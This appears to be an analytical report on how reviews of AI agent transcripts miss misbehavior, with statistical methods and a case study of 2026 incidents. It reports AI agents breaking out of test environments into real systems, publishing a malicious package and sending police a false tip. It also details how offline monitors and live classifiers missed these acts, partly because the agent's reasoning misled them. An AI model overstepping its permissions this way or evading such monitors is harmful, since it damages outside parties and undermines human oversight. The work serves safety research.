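### Dismissed flags and misplaced trust

Alarm fatigue means responding less to alarms after many of them have proved false. In the running example, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right about 97% of the time. The reviewer might not learn of the mistakes for months, if ever, so experience would do little to correct the habit.

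In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so these environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company did not say how many cases there were or why they happened. The backlog of faults that spring makes fatigue a plausible cause, but unclear standards could have had the same result. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work with the people who build the environments to make its flags more precise.

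Dismissing such a flag can be harmful. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to study the effects of faulty environments. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems.

People also dismiss correct flags in breast screening. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, an AI system read each mammogram first and a person read it second. The human readers missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the AI had correctly flagged. The study included more cancers than ordinary screening would, so people can reject correct flags even when what they are looking for is not extremely rare.

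People can also trust a flag too much. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes concerns from a Swedish trial with almost 55,000 women that radiologists agreed too often with wrong flags and not often enough with correct ones. Telling reviewers to trust the monitor more would lead them to dismiss fewer correct flags but accept more wrong ones. Reviewers need evidence they can check, such as the passage that triggered the flag.

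A reassuring summary can invite the same misplaced trust, as can an interface that makes agent logs easier to check.

### Which remedies work

Screening finds more cancers when a second person reads every mammogram. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, the first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82. The second readers called back 612 more women to find those 82. Laboratory results conflict on whether double reading reduces the prevalence effect itself.

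Having a second person read each flagged log doubles the reading time. Suppose each reviewer in the running example misses 30% of the bad acts in the logs they read. If their errors were independent, two reviewers would both miss only 9%, and the company would catch 64% of all bad acts instead of 49%. But reading every flagged log twice would take about 69 hours a week. In 40 hours, reviewers could read only 60 of the roughly 103 flagged logs twice, and the company would catch 37%. The company should therefore have someone read every flagged log once before assigning second readings.

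The case for short sessions is weaker. Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70 mammograms, but based on their figures, stopping at 60 instead of 150 would improve detection at the end of the batch by less than two percentage points. They note that earlier European advice on batch length relied mainly on expert opinion.

Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they had not looked at. Neither solved the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tested. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people after each answer whether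 they were right, but this also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues tested a version of this remedy with 102 students searching for a T among Ls. Targets appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary images. The researchers added 50 images, each followed by feedback. For about half of the students, the added images came in a single block, and 25 of the images contained a target. For the rest, all 50 contained a target and were scattered among the ordinary images. Both groups found more of the targets in the ordinary images than they did without the added images. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

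In a later experiment, adding targets improved accuracy even without feedback, mainly because it made targets seem more common. Feedback improved accuracy further. But people mostly got better at finding targets that resembled the added ones. When they searched for both Ts and Os, adding mostly Ts did little to help them find Os. Similarly, reviewers who often see planted file deletions may get better at noticing deletions but not leaked passwords.

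After reading the flagged logs, reviewers have five and a half hours left in the company's weekly budget. They could use that time to read 16 planted cases, which would raise the share of bad logs in the pile from 3.4% to about 16%. That would leave no time for random unflagged logs, and somebody would have to write realistic cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. But planted cases also measure how much reviewers miss, so they may be worth the effort even if they improve detection only slightly.

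Changing the question reviewers answer can also help. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of deciding whether a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, but in another study it returned when people had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. A company could ask reviewers to name the most worrying action in each log and have someone else decide whether it was misbehavior. But that second person would still see mostly harmless actions and would be prone to the same effect.

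### From images to text

Researchers have found the prevalence effect in searches of baggage images, cell samples and road scenes, among both amateurs and professionals. These are all visual tasks. A radiologist often reads a mammogram in about half a minute, while a reviewer in the running example spends 20 minutes on a flagged log and has to understand what the agent was doing.

The shift in threshold probably carries over best to log review, because it concerns how people judge ambiguous evidence. A reviewer who has seen 29 false alarms is likely to look for an innocent explanation of the thirtieth flag, whether it marks a shadow or a shell command. Stopping early should matter less when the monitor cites a passage, since the reviewer knows where to look. It could matter more in an unflagged log, which takes over four hours to read in full. Becker and colleagues' finding that planted targets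 guide the eye toward similar shapes is least certain to apply, although reviewers may learn to scan for particular words.

The batch-reading results apply better to summaries than to full logs. Reading 40 summaries at one minute each takes 40 minutes, not much longer than reading 40 mammograms, but reading 40 flagged logs takes more than 13 hours. A reviewer could therefore tire during the second or third log of a session.

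A company could measure the effect on its own reviewers by repeating the mammogram experiment with transcripts. It would first mix known bad transcripts into the normal queue, then give reviewers the same transcripts in a set where half were bad. However, reading 100 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take each reviewer about 33 hours, compared with three hours for the radiologists.

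## How to estimate what a review has missed

To calculate a review's recall, the company needs to know how many bad sessions the review missed. It can estimate that number by re-reading unflagged logs, planting known bad cases, or comparing what two monitors found. Each method relies on a different assumption.

### Re-reading unflagged logs

Suppose the monitor flags four of the week's five bad sessions, and reviewers confirm all four and then read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged logs. The fifth bad session has a 3% chance of being in that sample, so they will usually find nothing. In that case, by the rule of three, as many as about 100 of the unflagged sessions could be bad, and recall could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. This assumes that the reviewers recognize every bad session they read.

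If the sample does include the fifth session, the estimate is too high. One find in 3,000 sessions read implies about 33 missed sessions in 100,000, with a 95% interval from 1 to 186. The estimate is therefore zero in 97 weeks out of 100 and 33 in the other three, which averages to the correct figure of about one, although no single week's estimate is correct.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the largest factor by which one test result can change a belief. Below a certain rate of harm, Kaur finds, no clean result from a test of feasible size can provide a specified level of evidence for safety. The same reasoning applies to re-reading. If reviewers read a share f of the unflagged logs and find nothing, the odds that they missed one session rather than K rise by a factor of

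1 / (1 − f)^(K − 1)

With f = 3%, this factor is about 20 for K = 100 but only 1.13 for K = 5, so a clean sample of 3,000 logs is good evidence against 100 missed sessions but almost no evidence against five. Reviewers would have to read 53% of the unflagged logs to reach a factor of 20 for K = 5.

Lawyers use this method when they search large collections for documents relevant to a case. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. For the company, two percentage points would be 2,000 sessions. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately such samples can measure recall.

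A model can re-read far more than people can. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) looked for mentions of pregnancy in 5,018,079 Texas police reports of car crashes. A keyword screen flagged 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. The model also read 499,306 of the unflagged reports, about a tenth, so each case it found there represented about ten. Rafe and Das measured the model's errors against human readers, corrected for them, and estimated that 5,467 reports mentioned pregnancy, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. By that estimate, the screen and the model had missed about 2%.

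Those cases were about 20 times as common as the company's bad sessions. If the first monitor missed one bad session a week, and a second model re-read a tenth of the company's unflagged logs every week, the logs it re-read in a year would include about five of the 52 missed sessions. Finding five would give an estimate of 50 missed sessions, with an interval from 16 to 117. This estimate is useful, but it takes a year and requires the second model to detect what the first monitor missed.

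Re-reading a record also can't recover what it omits. Rafe and Das compared their count of pregnant drivers in crashes with the number they would expect from birth statistics, and found that police had noted at most 3.09% of that number in any year.

### Planting known cases

In a seeded test, the company knows the number of bad cases because it planted them. If the review catches 45 of 50 planted transcripts, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 96%. Catching 450 of 500 would narrow the interval to between 87% and 92%.

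Dividing the number of real finds by recall gives an estimate of how many real cases existed. If the review finds 45 real bad sessions over ten weeks and its recall is 90%, there were about 50, so it missed about five. Using the ends of the recall interval gives between two and twelve missed sessions. If reviewers instead re-read 30,000 unflagged logs over those ten weeks and found nothing, they could conclude only that the review had missed at most about 100 bad sessions.

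The calculation holds only if the planted cases are as hard to catch as the real ones. Suppose 40 of the 50 planted cases are crude and 10 are subtle, and the review catches 39 of the crude ones and 6 of the subtle ones. If 80% of real cases are subtle, recall on real cases is about 68%. The interval of 79% to 96% excludes that figure because it accounts only for chance, not for an unrealistic mix of planted cases.

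*DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace faults in data systems, shows how much planted faults can differ from real ones. Its planted faults shared essentially no fault types with a set of ten real incidents. The real incidents were almost all logic errors that produced no visible warning, while the planted faults included structural failures, some with obvious symptoms. However, more capable models performed better on both sets. A test with planted faults may therefore identify the better of two monitors even when its estimate of recall is wrong.

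Another risk is that language models often write the planted cases, and a monitor may do unusually well or badly on text from a particular model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) used Gemma 4 to write nearly all its material, so it repeated some tests with other models and checked whether effects known from earlier studies appeared in its data.

A company can also test whether planted transcripts look real. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes such a test for coding sessions in which a model simulated the results of tool calls. A judge comparing simulated sessions with real ones at first mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after OpenAI gave the simulator aids including the code repository and examples of earlier tool results.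 Such a test doesn't show whether real agents would misbehave as they do in the transcript. Replaying known incidents, as Anthropic did in 2026, avoids invented misbehavior but covers only the kinds already found.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports run seeded tests every day. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. It records whether the security officer reports the threat, and the officer gets feedback. Many countries require the system. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

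In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers at a European airport, where the average hit rate was 88%, to rate 600 of these images. The officers judged 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, and in others it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

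If officers learn to look for these flaws, their hit rate will overstate how well they detect real weapons. Log reviewers could learn similar shortcuts if planted transcripts contained mismatched dates or file names that appeared nowhere else. Reporting results separately for each kind of case, such as trays and bags, would keep the least realistic cases from distorting the results for the others.

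Airports also plant threats to counter the prevalence effect. If a company plants many cases during a test, recall may fall after it stops. The company also needs a secret list of the planted cases, so that nobody shuts down a real system in response to an invented attack.

### Comparing two monitors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then checking how many in a second catch have marks. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two monitors. Suppose monitor A finds 12 bad sessions, monitor B finds 10, and six are on both lists. B found half of A's 12, so its recall is about 50%. Its 10 finds should therefore be about half of all the bad sessions:

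N = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together, the monitors found 16 different sessions, so both missed about four.

When the counts are small, statisticians often prefer the Chapman estimator, which reduces bias by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. Here it gives (13 × 11)/7 − 1, or 19.4. The approximate 95% interval runs from 16, the number already found, to 25.

*A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* lists four assumptions behind capture-recapture estimates. The matches between lists must be correct, and no cases may enter or leave the population during the count. A company can meet these two by having people confirm the flags and by using a fixed week of logs. It is harder to ensure that the sources are independent and that each source is equally likely to catch every case.

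#### Shared blind spots

Suppose there are 40 bad sessions, and 20 of them involve a kind of misbehavior that neither monitor can detect. Among the other 20, A finds 12 and B finds 10, including six that both find, as before. The estimate is still 20, but the monitors have missed 24 sessions instead of four.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied the method to two text classifiers that searched 2,000 betting markets for references to African and Latin American countries. One matched keywords and found 49. The other judged meaning and found 56, including 30 that the first had also found. Together they found 75 references, and the Chapman estimate of the total was about 91. That estimate is probably too low because the classifiers tended to catch the same references.

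Language models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Judging sentences is a different task from detecting misbehavior, so monitors' errors could be more or less correlated than this.

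Using monitors from two companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, and are especially lenient when grading models from the same provider or family. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Comparing a model's flags with employee reports or a fixed rule might give more independent errors, if each method finds enough cases to compare.

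#### How researchers handle dependence

Epidemiologists often add a third source. The HIV study compared three lists of diagnoses in French children, which let the researchers estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depended on each other. They still had to assume that there was no additional three-way dependence, and the method can't detect a type of case that is missing from all three lists.

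Another approach is to merge sources that are likely to overlap. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* combined all its administrative databases into one source before comparing it with others, and used an estimator designed to give a lower bound. Two similar monitors are likely to miss the same incidents, which makes the estimate too low, so a company should treat the result as a minimum.

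Dependence is harder to correct when one source passes cases to another. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that the standard corrections can then be seriously biased. Two-stage review works this way, because the second monitor sees only what the first one flags. To use capture-recapture, the company would have to run both monitors separately on the same logs.

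Using a random sample as one of the sources guarantees independence. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used this design to count breast cancer recurrences among 1,029 patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 recurrences. Staff then checked the records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 12 of which the hospitals had reported. The estimated total was 161.5 recurrences (95% interval 130 to 204), so the hospital reports had caught about 40%.

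The sample was large enough because about 16% of the patients had a recurrence. The company would have to read about 19,000 logs to cover the same share of its sessions, and those logs would contain one bad session on average. When cases are this rare, a random second source has the same weakness as re-reading.

### Estimating how common misbehavior is

If a company knew how often its agents misbehaved, it could compare that rate with what its reviewers found. Research in 2025 and 2026 has improved estimates of this rate for language models, though mostly for single replies rather than long agent sessions.

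In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each prompt in a small test set will produce a harmful reply, since the same prompt can produce a harmless reply many times and then a harmful one. They extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to larger sets of prompts. To do this, they convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), because the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. If a forecast of five bad sessions a week were that uncertain, the true number could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50. That range is too wide to show whether a review that found four had missed any.

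*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate, with fewer samples, the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. The researchers alter the model's internal computations to make harmful replies more common, then weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful replies in 500 attempts, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to produce each one. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful reply.

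This method requires access to the model's internals, and its estimate applies only to the exact prompt tested. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of the prompt could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that estimates for extreme resource use varied widely between models and between sets of prompts. A company therefore can't assume that a rate measured on another model or another group of users applies to its own.

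In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) avoid artificial prompts by reusing real ChatGPT conversations. They replace the old model's last reply with one from the new model and count how often an automated grader finds misbehavior. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations to test the estimate. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5.

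The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the grader later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. A company that relied on the prediction would have thought a review that found two cases per 100,000 was complete, although the review had missed about 33.

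A grader that can't recognize some kind of misbehavior will miss it both before and after release, so close agreement between the two results does not show that the grader finds everything.

OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The running example's rate of 1 in 20,000 is above that limit if each session counts as one message. For much rarer failures, OpenAI still relies on tests that deliberately try to provoke them.

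### Finding where cases get lost

An overall recall figure doesn't show which stage of a review to improve. To find out, the company can put the same known cases through different versions of the review. Suppose it has 100 transcripts that contain misbehavior and sets an intervention window for each. Reviewers receive every case as a full log to read immediately, as a summary to read immediately, and as a summary in the normal queue.

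| Version | Cases recognized | Recognized within the window |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, read at once | 90 | 85 |
| Summary, read at once | 68 | 65 |
| Summary, read in the normal queue | 66 | 25 |

In this invented example, summarizing causes reviewers to miss 22 cases. Waiting in the queue barely changes how many cases they recognize, but it means 40 fewer findings arrive in time. The company should shorten the queue if it mainly wants to prevent harm, and improve the summaries if it mainly wants to know what its agents have done.

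No reviewer should see the same case twice, because they might remember it. The company can divide the cases into three groups and rotate them, so that each reviewer reads one group in each version. It should also include harmless transcripts, to compare false alarms across the versions.

Using the same cases throughout means that a difference between versions can't come from one set being harder. It also lets the company examine the individual cases that were missed. Suppose reviewers recognize 25 cases only in the full log and three only in the summary. The net loss is 22 cases, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 31. Someone who knows the answers can then read the 25 summaries. If 20 lack the evidence, the summarizer needs improvement. In the other five, the reviewer overlooked evidence that was in the summary.

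The monitor needs a similar test. Suppose it flags 70 of the 100 cases and reviewers recognize 63 of those, or 90%. The company can then give reviewers the 30 cases that the monitor missed, to estimate how many they would recognize if it flagged every case. If they recognize only 15 of the 30, because the same cases are hard for both, a perfect monitor would raise the total from 63 to 78. Applying the 90% rate to all 100 cases would overestimate the total as 90.

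## Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts in 2026

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic found several cases of serious misbehavior in transcripts that it had stored for weeks or months. It published enough dates and counts for readers to work out where its reviews had failed. It also replayed three of the transcripts to its monitors to see what they would have caught.

Before that summer, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes in real time. But its wider work on security and monitoring that spring overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

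Four incidents came from that gap. In each, Claude was attempting a hacking exercise that the same outside partner had built. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of real organizations.

A random sample can easily miss incidents like these. The four incidents involved seven runs, four of which attacked the same company. Reviewers who read a random 5% of runs would have had a 19% chance of reading at least one of those four runs, but only a 5% chance of reading the one run that published a malicious software package.

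### Three searches

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, after seeing transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By July 24, it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs.

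Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. Anthropic later explained that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. When they scanned it, they found a fourth incident, from January.

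The first search covered 141,006 runs but missed the January incident because its list of runs was incomplete and the transcript was never selected. Even a perfect reader would therefore have missed it. An independent record can reveal such omissions, just as it can help an auditor find unrecorded sales. For example, network logs from the machines that ran the evaluations could have shown which runs had reached the internet.

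Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. They came from training, cybersecurity tests, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude. The scan found the four incidents again and no others as severe.

An escalation rate of 1.9% still leaves far too many transcripts for people to read. Reading 9.2 million transcripts at 20 minutes each would take one person about 1,500 years of full-time work. Even if Claude had wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to check.

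### What the largest scan could have missed

Finding four known incidents again is a small test of recall. A scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. If the transcripts contained four more incidents, a scan with 50% recall would miss all of them about 6% of the time, so the result can't rule out a few more. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the scan, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

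Capture-recapture would give a more reassuring answer than the evidence supports, because the first and last searches both looked for internet access and would miss incidents that didn't involve it. The first search found three incidents, and the last found the same three and one more. The estimated total is therefore (3 × 4)/3, or four, which suggests that none are missing. But the last scan's first stage discarded about 472 million transcripts that showed no sign of internet access. This is a sensible way to look for break-ins over the internet, but it would also discard a session in which an agent deleted files on an internal network.

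The scan also did not establish what had happened in other organizations' tests. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's testing. Anthropic's September assessment did not cover that incident.

The searches also give no usable rate of misbehavior. Dividing the seven known runs by all 481 million transcripts gives 1 in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the 1 in 23,500 from the first search, because most of the 481 million came from agents that nobody had asked to break into anything. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, because the agents in the incidents were told to attack a target, ran in a faulty test environment, and lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic believes such behavior is unlikely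 in ordinary use, but these searches did not measure that.

### How long each discovery took

The table lists separately how long Anthropic took to find each event and how long it then took to tell the people affected. It includes a false tip that Claude sent to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic gave only the month for some events, so the delays for those events are ranges.

| Event | Date | Found | Time to detection | Time from detection to notification |
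|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth incident | January | August | 6 to 8 months | Less than 6 weeks |
| Earliest of the first three incidents | April | July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days |
| False homicide tip | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days | 9 days |

The search that found the April incident took one day. The rest of the delay came before the search began, so faster monitors would have saved at most one day. The search began only because another company had disclosed an incident of its own, not because a review was scheduled.

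Anthropic sent notifications to the three affected organizations on July 27. Three days later, it had reached two and was still trying to contact the third.

Anthropic took longer to understand the incidents than to find them. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, 47 days after finding the incidents, it concluded that this reasoning had been biased toward continuing the task. Anthropic now says it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

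### What faster review could have prevented

The malicious package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed and ran it. A daily review would have had at most a 4% chance of starting within that hour, and if reviewers had needed an hour to confirm the finding, the package would already have been taken down. If confirmation had taken 30 minutes, the company would have had to start a review every half hour to be sure of acting before the package came down.

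Even that schedule would not have prevented every installation, because some systems could have run the package in its first few minutes. The harm was limited mainly by other organizations' precautions. PyPI, the public library that hosted the package, removed it automatically. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. One company's system still leaked its passwords, which Claude used to enter that company's live database.

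Reviewers would have had much more time to intervene if they had looked for the plan to publish the package rather than the publication itself. Claude decided to publish at around action 67 of 1,881 and succeeded at around action 1,400. The incident runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so if the actions were evenly spaced, 7 to 24 hours passed between the decision and the publication. Someone who checked the unfinished transcript every six hours, with a 30-minute lag, could have stopped the run in time, while a reviewer who received the transcript only at the end could not.

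The longest delay may have mattered most. The same partner had built all four exercises, and in January Claude got onto the internet by the route that another model later used in one of the July report's three incidents. If reviewers had found the January incident within a month and traced its cause, engineers could have closed that route before April. Monthly reviews would have been frequent enough, as long as they included the January transcript.

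The discovery helped the victims even though it came late. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic's notification gave them their first chance to change stolen passwords and look for damage.

### Replaying the incidents to an offline monitor

Anthropic tested whether its offline monitoring would have caught the first three incidents. It used a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, followed by a second-stage filter. Anthropic designed this system mainly to detect catastrophic sabotage, but also expects it to catch unusually reckless actions.

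In the run where Claude Mythos 5 published the package, its talk of a simulation misled the monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

One percent of 1,881 actions is about 19 flags, which could be enough if a person read every one. But an earlier version of Anthropic's fuller monitor also flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, so a session with this flag rate may not stand out. Anthropic concluded that its system would probably have missed the incident. If half of the actions were flagged, the session would be hard to overlook.

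In the run by an internal research model, however, removing the reasoning would have hidden the incident from the monitor, which caught it only because the model noticed the harm it was doing and wrote about it. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the messages, tool calls and results, which Anthropic suggests may not reveal on their own whether any harm occurred. In the third incident, which involved Claude Opus 4.7, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack.

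Early in the Mythos 5 transcript, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was not on the real internet.

The safest choice is to review each session twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to escalate it if either review flags it. In this replay, that would have caught all three incidents. But it could nearly double false alarms, and in the running example, reviewers already have almost as many flags as they can read. A less demanding option is for one monitor to judge the actions without the reasoning while another searches the reasoning only for signs that the agent knows it is causing harm.

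#### Evidence in isolation and in context

Another experiment suggests why the reasoning was so persuasive. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% in isolation and 31% during the part of the run when it was debating whether the internet was real.

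A monitor that reads a long transcript from the beginning may adopt the agent's interpretation in the same way. Showing it short excerpts could avoid this, but some judgments need context. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. A monitor can't check that assumption from a single tool result, so each excerpt should come with the original instructions.

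Detection also depends on which part of the transcript a reviewer reads. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. A reviewer who read only the later part of the transcript would mostly have seen a confident agent working in what it called a simulation.

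Shortening the model's history had unpredictable effects on its answers. The run was too long for the model to keep in full, so it twice continued from a shortened version. After the first shortening, the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm fell to almost zero. After the second, it rose to about 40%. The reader here was the agent itself rather than a monitor, but the result shows that shortening the same history can shift a reader's judgment in either direction.

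All of these results come from a few transcripts, and Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify what the agents wrote. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the exact percentages. The rise from 1% to 50% is one of those comparisons, but it comes from a single run. Anthropic left the January incident out of the replay because it found that incident much later.

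### Whether live checks would have stopped the incidents

Offline monitors could at best have shortened the delay, so Anthropic also tested several checks that work during a session. One was the auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, its coding product. It examines actions before they run and can deny them. The agent may then try something else, but after three denials in a row, the classifier asks the user what to do.

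| Agent in the incident | Actions the offline monitor flagged | Actions the auto-mode classifier would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 1%, or 50% without reasoning | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 50% during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Some, because the model described the harm | 7% |

Blocking an action does not always stop an agent. In a limited number of tests that continued from a blocked action, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. The internal research model rarely continued after a block, but the classifier blocked so few of its actions that Anthropic could not rely on the classifier to prevent harm.

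For an agent that stops when blocked, the timing of the first block matters more than the total share of actions blocked. If the blocked 7% were spread randomly, the first block would come after about 14 actions on average, early in the more than 250 actions the model spent breaking into other systems. But if the blocked actions were clustered near the end, the damage would already have occurred. Anthropic thinks the rate was low because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow.

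The classifiers that stop users from hacking with Claude would have blocked all three incidents, but they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, apparently because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have blocked the legitimate part of the test too, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations. When Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the agent had reached the public internet. Like the monitor in Han and colleagues' study that rejected every batch of eight actions, they flagged legitimate actions along with the misbehavior.

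After the July discoveries, Anthropic built a live classifier to detect agents that probe or escape a test environment, or unexpectedly reach the internet. Anthropic reports that this type of monitor reliably catches the behavior in the incidents. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the others because Anthropic built the monitor in response to these incidents. A better test would use incidents its designers had not seen.

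### The false homicide tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less severe misbehavior, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a police department's tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page did not contain a description of the perpetrator.

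Anthropic says Claude's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid filling in forms. A monitor that applied these rules literally might therefore have passed the session. Searching for unexpected internet access would not have helped much, because Claude was supposed to visit real websites. A reviewer would have had to notice one harmful form among many ordinary page visits.

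ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the police account. The tip arrived at 11:27 p.m. on July 18, went to spam, and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic told the police it had discovered the incident on September 28, but did not notify them until October 7. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable and demanded stronger safeguards.

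The full delay was 81 days, of which detection took 72 and notification took nine. If Anthropic had detected the tip the next day and still taken nine days to report it, the police would have known by July 28. They would have known by September 28 if Anthropic had reported the tip on the day it was found. Faster detection would have saved far more time, but Anthropic still took three times as long to notify the police as it took to notify the organizations in the July incidents. For the police, notification is part of the review lag, because they can't use a finding until they hear about it.

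Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. For the tip, this is consistent with the police account, but only because the spam filter kept it from investigators. The small impact does not resolve the complaint about the delay, since investigators who received the tip could have spent weeks on a false lead before Anthropic found it.

The discovery also does not contradict the result of the 481-million-transcript scan, which Anthropic had published 19 days earlier. That result ruled out only incidents of similar or worse severity than the four break-ins, and Anthropic considers the behavior in its October report significantly less severe. A company that reports that a search found no incidents should therefore state how severe an act had to be to count as one.

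### Changes to monitoring

By August 31, Anthropic had restarted its internal cybersecurity evaluations with the live classifier in place. It had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a similar classifier to them. Anthropic modified the training classifier to avoid teaching models to evade it, which can happen when a monitor affects what a model learns.

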